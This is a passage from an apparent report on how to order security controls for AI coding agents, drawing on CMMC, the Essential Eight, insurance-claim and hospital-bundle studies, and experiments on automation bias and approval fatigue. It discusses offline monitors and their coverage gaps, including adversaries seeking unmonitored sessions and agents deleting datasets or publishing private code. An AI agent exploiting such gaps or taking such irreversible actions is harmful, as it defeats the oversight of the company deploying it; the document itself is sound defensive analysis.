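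Whatever its score, a company can never postpone six requirements: the security plan, control of connections to outside systems, control of what the company posts publicly, escorts for visitors, records of physical access and management of physical access. All except the plan are worth only one point each. These five are probably on the list because they also belong to Level 1, which allows no postponement.

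The limit on what a contractor may postpone is much stricter than the 80 per cent threshold. A contractor with one five-point gap scores 105 but gets no conditional status. Another could have 22 one-point gaps, score 88 and qualify, if none of the 22 is on the list of six. SAMM sets no such limit, so the firm in the earlier example could leave its payment system untested and still get full marks.

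CMMC gives partial credit for two measures, encryption and multi-factor authentication. A contractor that requires multi-factor authentication only for remote and privileged users loses three points instead of five. According to the regulation, companies usually start with these users because they are few and more critical, which is a sensible order within a single measure. But that three-point gap is too large to fix later, so the contractor has to require multi-factor authentication for everyone else before it can get even conditional status.

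Law360's *How DOD Can Improve Flexibility Under Proposed Cyber Rule* objected that contractors could postpone only the easiest requirements and not the harder, perhaps costlier ones. That is a burden for a small company, but the cost of closing a gap has no bearing on how dangerous the gap is. Unlike a maturity score, the rule also prevents a company without the required status from winning the contract. This keeps new sensitive work away from the company until the essentials are in place, so its gaps do less harm in the meantime.

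CMMC allows some flexibility, because assessors count a requirement with a temporary deficiency as met if the company has a plan to fix it and is making progress. The requirements that can't be postponed are different at Level 3. They include a security operations centre and an incident response team, so a contractor must be able to respond to incidents from the start.

### The three rules applied to coding agents

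If the example company started with broad, easy-to-add protection, it would give every agent a standard configuration and add logs and an offline monitor wherever they are easy to connect. Levelling would mean putting a basic version of each measure on all four surfaces, including a simple rule that blocks the most obviously dangerous commands. If it began with the essentials, it would first list the actions it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset or publishing private code. No agent could take those actions until an access limit or human approval was in place.

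The rules differ most on the contractor platform, which has only 200 of the 10,000 weekly sessions. If connecting it to the monitor costs as much as connecting everything else, the company would connect it last on cost alone. Under levelling, the company would have to connect the platform before improving the monitor on the coding tool. Under the essentials rule, it could leave the platform unmonitored for now if agents there can't reach the private code or the datasets.

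The rule that prevents the most harm depends on how much of the danger comes from irreversible actions. Suppose the company can afford one of three plans this quarter. The broad plan prevents 40 per cent of the harm from ordinary mistakes and none of the irreversible harm. The essentials plan prevents 90 per cent of the irreversible harm and none of the ordinary harm. The level plan buys a basic version of both, which prevents 30 per cent of the ordinary harm and 60 per cent of the irreversible harm.

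| Share of expected harm that is irreversible | Broad plan prevents | Level plan prevents | Essentials plan prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 33% | 9% |
| 30% | 28% | 39% | 27% |
| 60% | 16% | 48% | 54% |

With these made-up figures, levelling is best when irreversible harm makes up between about 14 and 50 per cent of the total. It does well because a basic version of a measure gives more than half the benefit for half the money. If half the money bought only half the benefit, levelling would never be better than both of the other plans. So levelling makes most sense when the first bit of effort on each measure achieves a lot, or when the company has little idea where its harm will come from.

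Irreversible harm can easily make up half of the total even when it is rare. If ordinary mistakes cost the company 100 units a year and losing a dataset would cost 1,000, a 10 per cent annual chance of losing it is enough to reach half. The company can also start on the essentials very cheaply by taking permissions away from the agents. They will do less useful work as a result, but the company doesn't have to wait for next year's budget.

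However, the company shouldn't copy CMMC's own list of essentials. In the NIST standard behind CMMC, keeping audit logs (requirement 3.3.1) carries five points, but protecting them from alteration (requirement 3.3.8) carries one, so a contractor may postpone it. For a company that relies on an offline monitor, protecting the logs from its own agents is essential.

The frameworks still overlap at the start. At Level 1 of the Essential Eight, an organisation scans its network at least every two weeks to find out what is on it. A defence contractor can't be assessed without a description of its systems. Both frameworks also include early limits on who can access what. Making an inventory of agents and removing the permissions they don't need would be a good first stage under any of the three rules.

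### Whether past attacks are a good guide

An order based on past attacks reflects real events, but the frameworks age, and AI agents change quickly. Version 2.0 of the Community Defense Model uses Verizon's 2020 breach report and a version of ATT&CK from the same period. Its five attack types all involve someone attacking or misusing a system, so they don't cover accidents such as an agent mistakenly deleting a dataset while trying to free disk space. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight cybersecurity guidance* similarly criticises the Essential Eight for still centring on traditional networks after the 2023 update and leaving organisations to adapt it to newer threats such as AI-powered attacks.

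Some of the eight measures carry over to agents much better than others. Application control blocks unapproved programs, so it doesn't stop a coding agent that the company has approved. Multi-factor authentication checks the engineer at login but does little to limit what the agent does afterwards. Restricted privileges and protected backups work whether a person or an agent issues the command. At Level 1, ordinary accounts can't change or delete backups, so if an agent running under such an account deletes a dataset, the company can restore it.

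The parts of an order that depend on consequences will probably last longer than the parts that depend on techniques. Attackers may find new ways to make an agent publish private code, but publishing it will remain just as harmful. CMMC's point weights have this advantage because they reflect what could happen if a requirement is missing. But regulations are slow to change, and CMMC still assesses contractors against Revision 2 of the NIST standard because the department needs new rulemaking to move to Revision 3.

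Guidance can change faster. ASD's security manual used to recommend that AI applications flag risky actions for human approval before carrying them out. ASD's *September 2026 changes* (2026) strengthened this to recommend that applications require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. Under this guidance, the example company would adopt approval of irreversible cluster jobs first, even if the records of past attacks supported a different order.

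Frequent changes to the requirements can lower scores, as the Australian figures for 2024 show. Managers who see their score fall after a year of work may conclude that the programme is failing, or resist the next update. A company can reduce this problem by reporting progress against both the old and new requirements for a while.

The ASD Essentials still ties many of its actions to known attack techniques, but it gives organisations more freedom to decide what to improve first, and so relies more on judgement. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, told Information Age that it is better to ask whether security works than whether an organisation has ticked a box, but that someone has to be able to answer that question. Australia has just over 400 registered government security assessors, who mostly work for government and large businesses.

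ASD's *Cyber security principles* (2026), on which the Essentials draws, says that its principles are interdependent, that organisations must implement them collectively, and that their numbering doesn't indicate an order. That may be right for a finished programme, but a company that can afford only two measures this year still has to choose which two. It could fix the order of measures for actions it can't undo and review the order of the rest whenever its agents get a new tool or permission, since an annual review could leave a new capability unprotected for months.

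## Measured outcomes of higher maturity and of partly adopted controls

The adoption orders in maturity models and security frameworks are based mostly on expert judgement or on records of how attackers work. Outcome studies count problems after adoption, comparing defects, insurance claims or infections between organisations or in one organisation at different times. Some also compare partial with fuller adoption. These studies rarely compare two orders of adopting the same measures, so their evidence about order is mostly indirect.

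### Maturity levels and severe defects

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, examined 30 software products from one large IT firm. Products made at higher levels of the Capability Maturity Model, the forerunner of CMMI, had better quality. Working at a higher level took extra effort, but the firm saved more effort by having fewer defects to fix.

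A quality programme can reduce defects without reducing harm if it mainly removes the easy ones. Hewlett-Packard aimed to cut both its defect density and its critical and serious defects tenfold. After nine years, defect density had fallen sixfold, but critical and serious defects had fallen only 2.5-fold.

In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) analysed 7,545 defects from twenty years of work on one inventory management system, during which the developer rose from maturity level 1 to level 5. They modelled the chance that a defect, once found, was severe, meaning that it crashed the system or broke an important function. Around average values, a one-level increase was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in the severe share of defects found before the customer accepted the software, and a drop of 14 points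 for defects found afterwards.

The benefit depended heavily on the project. For defects found before acceptance, the model gave these severe shares:

| Type of project | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 61% | 60% |
| High complexity | 66% | 45% |
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

When the requirements were vague, the maturity level made little difference before acceptance. Similarly, a formal review process for agents probably can't do much if nobody has decided what the agents are allowed to do. A company with a few simple agents may also gain little from such a process.

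The 7,545 defects come from several dozen projects at a single developer, so the effective sample is smaller than the defect count. The developer's maturity level mostly rose over time, so better tools or growing knowledge of the system could explain part of the improvement. Harter and colleagues found that neither team experience nor turnover predicted defect severity. The maturity level also fell from 3 to 2 in the thirteenth year before recovering, which helps a little to separate the effect of maturity from that of time.

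The bigger limitation for a company choosing an order is that the model uses a single number for maturity, with one slope, so it can't show whether moving from level 1 to 2 helped as much as moving from 4 to 5, or whether one of the steps did harm. The results support reaching a high level on large, complex projects, but they don't show whether stopping halfway helps.

### Why better-run projects can report more vulnerabilities

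Open-source software allows much larger comparisons because anyone can inspect how a project works. The OpenSSF Scorecard tool automatically checks a project's public code repository for up to 18 security practices, such as reviewing code before accepting it. It scores each practice from 0 to 10 and calculates a weighted average.

Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, compared these scores with the number of reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages. Each extra point was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, although they had expected fewer. The score explained only 4 per cent of the variation.

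Popularity may explain the result. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and widely used software attracts more people who test or attack it. Projects with more developers also tend to have more vulnerabilities. The researchers compared recent scores with every vulnerability ever reported, so a project that had improved its practices after a bad year would have both a high score and a long record of vulnerabilities. The sample also excluded packages with no reported vulnerabilities, so it left out any package whose good practices had kept its count at zero.

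Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, studied the question again with 146,951 JavaScript packages, this time counting the vulnerabilities that were still open, including those in each package's dependencies. They matched packages that scored above the median with lower-scoring ones of similar age, size, popularity, developer activity and number of dependencies. The higher-scoring packages had an estimated 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities, reversing the direction of the earlier result.

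That result is probably partly circular, because the overall score partly measures the outcome it is supposed to predict. Zahan and Williams describe the score as an average of all 18 checks, one of which is the number of open vulnerabilities. A package with none gets full marks on that check, and a package with more than nine gets zero.

Their tests of individual practices avoid this problem, and the results are more mixed. Four of the five practices most closely related to the vulnerability count were associated with fewer vulnerabilities. The fifth, code review, was associated with more, perhaps because reviewers find problems that would otherwise stay hidden. Packages with higher overall scores also took about 75 days longer, on average, to update vulnerable components, though only 15 per cent of packages had data on this. The delay appeared in smaller, older projects with fewer contributors,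 while larger and newer ones were faster. Zahan and Williams suggest that the practices add work that small projects struggle to absorb. If so, adding a safeguard can delay fixes for known problems, which is one way an unfinished stage could raise risk.

A company will have the same counting problem when it switches on an agent monitor. Suppose the example company's agents cause 100 harmful incidents a month and staff notice 10 of them. A new offline monitor leads to changes that prevent 20, and it flags 60 per cent of the remaining 80. The company now records at least 48 incidents instead of 10, although the actual number has fallen from 100 to 80. To judge the monitor, the company needs a count that doesn't depend on what the monitor flags, such as the number of times staff restore data from backups. It could also have people read a random sample of sessions in full, before and after the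 change.

### Careful firms and attacked firms

Any comparison between adopters and non-adopters can be confounded: something else, such as how careful a firm is, may influence both who adopts a measure and who comes to harm. Suppose a control has no effect, and 400 of 500 careful firms adopt it but only 100 of 500 careless firms do. Each year, 2 per cent of careful firms and 6 per cent of careless firms suffer a breach. That amounts to 14 of the 500 adopters and 26 of the 500 non-adopters, so the control appears to cut the risk by almost half.

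Confounding can also hide a real benefit. Suppose firms that criminals often target face a 20 per cent annual risk of a breach. After some bad experiences, they install a control that halves the risk to 10 per cent. Other firms, whose risk is 5 per cent, don't install it. The adopters still suffer breaches at twice the rate of the others, so someone comparing the groups might conclude that the control raises the risk.

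Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, give a likely real example. Among organisations hit by ransomware, 69 per cent of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, doesn't help anyone restore encrypted files. Well-run organisations probably had both multi-factor authentication and a way to recover. They also point out that financial firms suffer many attacks despite investing in the best controls, because criminals target them more.

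Zahan and Williams matched similar packages, but matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. They could pair packages by age and downloads but not by how much the developers cared about security. Their data also came from a single point in time, so they couldn't tell whether the practices came before the good results.

### Which controls go with fewer incidents

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies of how security controls relate to real incidents and extracted 128 results. Eleven of the studies came from industry and seven from universities. Their measures differed too much to compare effect sizes directly, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top within individual studies.

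Reducing what an attacker can reach, for instance by closing unused network connections and enforcing secure settings, ranked first. Installing security updates quickly ranked second. Monitoring was also associated with fewer or cheaper incidents, but its results were weaker and came only from questionnaires. This gives some support for removing unnecessary permissions at the example company before refining its monitor. However, most of these studies concern outsiders breaking into a network, whereas an agent is already inside.

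The ranking also favours controls that are easy to study. Researchers can scan the internet for open connections and missing updates, but they need a firm's cooperation to learn about its internal permissions or monitoring. A low rank, or no rank, may only mean that few people have studied the control. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data they include, but commercial bias is less of a worry because their top two measures are routine IT work rather than products that are easy to sell.

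In one study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. The example company's busiest surface is therefore likely to have the most incidents even if it is the best protected.

A survey of Israeli firms examined six easy controls, including strong passwords, prompt updates and two-factor authentication. Adopting all six was associated with a fall in the share of firms reporting an attack from 80 to 42 per cent. The published result doesn't show which controls accounted for the fall, or how much adopting only three or four would help. The firms also reported their own attacks, so the survey has the same detection problem as the vulnerability counts.

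Researchers at Lancaster University assessed Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that certifies basic security measures, using the networks of four hypothetical firms. They drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of 10,000 and found that 137 could have affected the firms. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of those 137.

That figure is not the share of attacks the scheme would stop. Woods and Seymour object that real attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random and only ever exploit about 5 per cent of them. The test also assumed that the firms installed updates promptly, which many don't. The UK government has reported that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. The claims data come from real firms, but these firms chose to adopt the controls, so much of the difference could be because they were more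 careful in general.

### Multi-factor authentication on some access or all of it

Multi-factor authentication works very well for individual accounts, but the benefit looks much smaller for whole organisations. In one study that Woods and Seymour reviewed, it cut the risk of compromise for Microsoft accounts by 99 per cent. In another, prompts on a user's device prevented 94 per cent of attacks on Google accounts that began with phishing and 76 per cent of targeted attacks. Both studies used data from the company that supplied the accounts.

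The organisation-level figures come from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. Marsh McLennan, which owns a large insurance broker, matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with US insurance claims and notices of possible claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the rate of claims among firms that answered no by the rate among those that answered yes. A ratio above 1 means firms with the control had a lower rate of claims.

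| Where the firm requires multi-factor authentication | Ratio | Claim rate compared with firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login | 1.25 | 20% lower |
| Administrator accounts | 0.85 | 18% higher |
| Most critical or sensitive data and systems | 0.84 | 19% higher |
| All three | 1.44 | 31% lower |

Marsh McLennan concludes that multi-factor authentication has a strong effect only when a firm implements it fully. This is plausible, because a thief with a stolen password can look for a login that requires only the password. If true, it would also be an important result for partial adoption in general.

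But the ratios don't establish it. Marsh McLennan analysed each question without accounting for the firm's other answers, so the firms that protect administrator accounts include those that protect everything. So the 0.85 figure doesn't describe firms that protect only administrator accounts, although the report presents it that way. It's also unclear whether the comparison group for all three measures was firms with none of them or all other firms.

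If the ratios reflect more than chance, some partly protected firms must have had very different claim rates from fully protected ones, but the published figures don't show which firms those were. The figures have no margins of error, so the two ratios below 1 may be due to chance. They may instead reflect firms that tightened access after an attack. To measure partial adoption, Marsh McLennan would have to group firms by their exact combination of answers, such as remote login only, or remote login and administrator accounts but not critical data.

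Other results in the report show that the ratios may depend a lot on how well run the firms were. Firms that aimed to fix high-severity vulnerabilities within a week had a ratio of 2.19, while those with the same target for critical vulnerabilities, which are more dangerous, had a ratio of 1.57. Only 24 per cent of firms had the one-week target for high-severity vulnerabilities, compared with 53 per cent for critical ones. The rarer target probably had the higher ratio because the firms that set it were the most diligent.

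The highest ratio, 5.58, was for tools that automatically enforce secure settings. Since 96 per cent of firms had such tools, the ratio depends on the few that didn't. Among 1,000 firms, 40 would lack them. If 2 per cent of the other 960 made a claim, a ratio of 5.58 would mean four or five claims among the 40, and two fewer claims would lower the ratio to about 3. Firms that lack such common tools may also be neglecting many other things.

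Marsh McLennan has a commercial interest in the subject, since its businesses arrange insurance and advise clients on risk. The firms also had a reason to describe a partial rollout as complete, because insurers had made certain controls a condition of cover. If many did so, the firms that answered yes would include poorly protected ones, and the controls would look less effective than they are.

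### Coverage in steps of 25 per cent

Marsh's later analysis, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), gives better evidence on partial coverage of endpoint detection and response, which is software that watches a computer for suspicious activity and can intervene. Each 25 per cent increase in the share of workstations and laptops with this software was associated with a further 10 per cent drop in the likelihood of a breach.

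If those reductions compound, covering half the machines would lower the likelihood by 19 per cent and covering all of them by 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴). Half the coverage would bring slightly more than half the benefit, which suggests that a partly deployed monitor is worth having. The residual-risk formula gives roughly the same pattern when the uncovered machines are no more dangerous than the rest and attackers don't seek them out.

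The gain could still be larger in the last steps than a single figure for each step suggests. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) notes that firms with the software on every workstation and laptop had measurably better outcomes than those with partial coverage. Fuller coverage may also reflect better management, since a firm that keeps track of all its laptops is probably well run in other ways.

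Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) also reports that firms running endpoint software in blocking mode were less likely to be breached than those that didn't, and that security teams working around the clock were associated with better outcomes than basic monitoring. Both results fit the argument that detection is more useful when a person or an automated tool can act on it in time.

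These differences in use have become easier to see because most firms now have the basic tools. Risk & Insurance reports that between 2023 and 2025 the share of firms with endpoint detection rose from 82 to 91 per cent, and the share with a target time for fixing critical vulnerabilities rose from 53 to 89 per cent. Asking firms only whether they have these controls therefore does little to distinguish between them.

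Organisations that regularly held breach-response drills were 13 per cent less likely to suffer a material cyber event. Marsh suggests that drills encourage better security habits and stronger controls. A quick response could also stop a small intrusion from becoming a serious one. But careful firms are also more likely to hold drills, and these data can't separate the explanations.

### Hospital bundles and near-complete compliance

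Hospitals have studied partial compliance more directly. A central line is a tube that doctors place in a large vein, often in intensive care, and bacteria that enter along it can cause a dangerous bloodstream infection. To prevent these infections, hospitals use a bundle, a short list of steps such as washing hands, using sterile drapes and cleaning the skin with antiseptic.

In *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units*, Furuya, Dick and colleagues (2011) examined how infection rates related to bundle policies and compliance at 250 US hospitals. About half had a written policy, but a policy alone was not associated with fewer infections. Rates were lower only where a unit had a policy, monitored whether staff followed it, and found compliance of at least 95 per cent. Fewer than four in ten of the units that monitored compliance reported reaching that level.

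Furuya and colleagues also found that units that consistently carried out even one step of the bundle had fewer infections, which suggests that an incomplete bundle can still be useful. They estimated that a unit with poor compliance could cut its infection rate by more than a third by reaching high compliance on a single step. For a unit that can't do everything at once, it seems better to do one step nearly every time than several steps occasionally.

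The comparison covers a single point in time, and the hospitals reported their own compliance. Units that reach 95 per cent are probably careful in other ways too. Lower compliance may also have had some benefit, even though none was detected. If a bundle protects each patient who receives it, a unit that uses it for half its patients should prevent some infections, but the effect might be too small to detect among the other differences between hospitals.

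A smaller study suggests that bundles of controls can help even when compliance is incomplete. Padilla Fortunatti (2017), in *Impact of two bundles on central catheter-related bloodstream infection*, followed an intensive care unit as it introduced one bundle for inserting catheters and another for maintaining them. Compliance reached 94.7 per cent for insertion but only 62.9 per cent for maintenance. Infections still fell from 3.48 to 1.52 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

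The insertion bundle may have caused most of the improvement, and other changes in the unit could have contributed. The study was also small, covering 444 lines. If each stayed in for ten days, the lower rate would amount to about seven infections, so a few more by chance would have made the improvement look much smaller.

The example company may have a written policy that someone must review each flag within an hour, but it also needs to record how often people comply and to act when they don't. If it can't staff every surface, it may do better to respond reliably on one before sending flags from all of them to an overworked team. Furuya and colleagues' result for single steps gives some support to this order.

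The 95 per cent threshold itself shouldn't be carried over to AI monitoring. Lines are fairly similar to one another, so missing 5 per cent of them leaves a similar share of the danger, but missing 5 per cent of agent sessions could mean missing the entire contractor platform. An adversary may also search for unmonitored sessions, which has no equivalent in bacterial infection. Even 95 per cent coverage may therefore be far too low for deliberate harm, though monitoring half the activity could be quite useful for ordinary accidents.

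Hospitals can also detect infections through laboratory tests, whether or not staff followed the bundle. A company has no such check on surfaces it doesn't log, so it could have excellent compliance figures without knowing whether its monitoring made any difference.

### A trial that could measure each stage

A company that controls its own rollout can avoid much of the confounding by randomizing the order in which units receive a measure. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every unit eventually receives the measure. Researchers in The Gambia used the design in the 1980s to study hepatitis B vaccination while introducing the vaccine across the country over several years.

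Suppose the example company has twelve engineering teams and can connect only four a month to a new monitor. It assigns the teams at random to three groups.

| Group | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No monitor | Monitor | Monitor | Monitor |
| B | No monitor | No monitor | Monitor | Monitor |
| C | No monitor | No monitor | No monitor | Monitor |

January provides a baseline. In February, analysts can compare group A with groups B and C, and in March they can compare A and B with C. In April, they can see whether group C changes once it gets the monitor. A new model or a busy month affects all the groups, so analysts won't mistake it for an effect of the monitor. Careful teams are no more likely than careless ones to go first, and a team can't move up because it has just had an accident.

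The groups need enough incidents for a reliable comparison. Suppose each team has ten small incidents a month without the monitor and 7.5 with it. Across February and March, the analysts would expect 90 incidents in the twelve team-months with the monitor and 120 in the twelve without. Chance alone typically produces a gap of around 15, and more if teams differ a lot. A gap of 30 would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive, and the company would need more teams or months to be confident.

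A trial this small can't measure a disaster that happens once in ten years. The company could instead count near misses, or plant harmless test cases and count how many lead to a timely response. Either way, it should remove every agent's permission to delete the only copy of a dataset before the trial starts, rather than leave it to chance which teams' agents have that permission.

The analysts should count total harm for each team, not harm per session, and include surfaces that the monitor doesn't cover. Otherwise they could miss risk compensation or displacement. Displacement can also distort the comparison between groups. If engineers in group A borrow group C's access for risky work, group C will look worse than it is, which exaggerates the monitor's benefit.

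With a small change, the same design could test the order of adoption. For a few months, the company could give a third of its teams only the monitor, a third only a blocking control, and the rest neither. Comparing the groups would show whether each measure alone was safer than neither, and which was safer if the rollout stopped there. The company could then give every team the measures it lacks. Once all teams have both, any difference between the first two groups in total harm since the start would reflect the order in which they adopted the measures.

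## Experiments on false confidence

The worry that a new monitor could make a company less safe combines three claims: people overestimate how much the monitor protects them, they then check less themselves or let agents do more, and this causes more harm than the monitor prevents. If staff overrate the monitor but work as before, the company is no less safe. If they relax a little, the monitor may still prevent more harm than their carelessness causes.

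Most experiments test whether people check less, and some also measure what people believe. Very few measure the net effect on harm. The best evidence on the net effect comes from road safety, where researchers can count deaths without knowing what drivers believed.

### Seat belts and riskier driving

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the car safety rules the United States introduced in the 1960s, such as compulsory seat belts and padded dashboards, had not reduced road deaths. In his model, as explained in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. A seat belt makes a crash less likely to kill the driver, so going faster adds less risk, and a rational driver goes faster. The model doesn't predict how much faster, so Peltzman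 estimated the size of the effect from accident data for 1947 to 1972. He found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians.

Drivers in Peltzman's model know how much a seat belt protects them and give up some of the extra safety to drive faster, so their behavior doesn't depend on false confidence. Engineers who understand their AI monitor perfectly well could likewise take more risks because of it.

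Later studies mostly found a smaller reaction. Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and accounted for more factors, such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some evidence of extra pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent, while deaths rose by 7.8 per cent among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent among cyclists. They left open whether something other than the law had caused those rises.

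*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on belt use from every US state. It found that belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than the government's road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant evidence that drivers compensate by driving less carefully. According to an entry of the same title in FORRT's atlas of replications, a 2023 reanalysis reached a consistent result, linking the stricter type of belt law to 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among people in vehicles.

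People can react to protection without thinking about it. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, asked people to wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task where the helmet offered no protection. But taking more risks in the laboratory needn't mean more injuries on the road. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* summarizes mixed evidence on whether helmeted cyclists ride differently, and cites a meta-analysis in which helmets reduced injuries.

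The road evidence therefore counts against the strong claim that people cancel out the whole benefit of a safety measure by taking more risks. But it may understate the problem for a company, because a driver who speeds risks his own life, while an engineer who gives an AI agent too much access mostly risks the company's data. The engineer's situation is closer to moral hazard, where someone takes less care because another party bears the loss.

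### When staff are likely to compensate

In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund proposed that risk compensation is likely when people notice a safety measure, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so.

Engineers at the example company may barely notice an offline monitor. It reads their sessions at midnight, never interrupts them and seldom leads to a conversation. A blocking control is much more noticeable because it stops commands while they watch. Vrolix reports a similar contrast in cars, where drivers compensate more for antilock brakes, which they can feel working, than for airbags.

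Managers notice the monitor more than the engineers do, because they approved its budget and see its dashboard every week. They also have a strong motive to relax other rules, since every manual approval slows the work, and they have the authority to do it. The managers who dropped approvals for cluster jobs in the earlier example met all four conditions.

Of the four, freedom is the easiest for a company to control. It can keep agents' permissions fixed until it has measured what the monitor catches.

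*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence on whether safeguards embolden developers. It surveyed 203 developers about how much autonomy they gave coding agents in eleven kinds of work and which safeguards they used. If safeguards emboldened developers, those with more safeguards should have granted more autonomy, but none of the 110 combinations tested showed a significant association. However, cautious developers may both install more safeguards and grant less autonomy, which would hide any emboldening effect. The survey also relied on self-reports from a single point in time.

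### People who check the output of AI

Automation complacency means watching an automated system less closely because it usually works. Automation bias is the closely related tendency to rely on the system's output despite evidence against it. Both can affect careful people. Reviews by Parasuraman and Manzey and by Goddard and colleagues, which cover aviation, medicine and other fields, treat both as recurring problems and connect them with workload and attention.

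*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
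|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, and almost a third of the later ones were wrong, so the figures don't predict error rates with a real product. But they show that a good first impression can leave even experts open to bad advice.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors given recommendations with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given unaltered ones, a difference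 of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

Other experiments found smaller effects. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. In 560 assessments, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times (about 7 per cent) and from wrong to right 29 times. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the fall in the mammogram study.

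All of these experiments test whether people defer to a tool that gives a wrong answer. Under partial monitoring, the tool more often gives no answer because it doesn't cover what happened. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias in 3.9 per cent of US Military Academy cadets and 9.0 per cent of the general public, but its design could only detect people following bad advice, not people failing to act because no advice came.

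### When the tool covers only part of the work

A medical experiment comes closer to testing partial coverage. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once. An AI scored the likelihood of each cause. After the clinicians had done three cases without AI, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either all of the AI's scores or only some. For the second group, the software hid every wrong score and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

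On the causes that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent when they saw its incorrect scores. Hiding those scores restored only part of the lost accuracy. With the scores hidden, clinicians also missed needed treatments significantly more often than without AI, even though each had ticked a box confirming that a hidden score did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

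The participants may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. Or they may have stopped looking for another cause because the scores they could see seemed to explain the patient's symptoms. Either reaction would be a problem for a company that monitors its coding tool but not its contractor platform, because a reviewer who sees a clean report on one half of an agent's task may check the other half less carefully.

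Labels on images have a similar effect. In the user study *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people who saw labels on some AI-generated images were more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabelled ones, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the effect persists even after the labelling policy is explained to people. These studies test whether people overestimate how much the labelling covers, but not what they then permit.

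*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured both confidence and checking among 36 people who used a coding agent on short programming tasks. Each solution had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand it in. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code passed the checks but contained a hidden defect.

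Participants handed in 43 of the 71 tasks with the defect still there. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. They went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. But in 23 tasks they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to look again. In another five, their own test exposed the defect and they didn't recognise it.

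So a warning about limited coverage didn't prevent overconfidence. However, the experiment can't show that the checks caused the overconfidence, because every participant had them. People might have been just as sure of the agent's code without the checks.

### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve each risky action is a weaker blocking control than it looks if the person doesn't read the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 per cent.

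A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. The rate also can't show what users believe. Some may trust the agent too much, while others may know they aren't reading and just want to finish their work.

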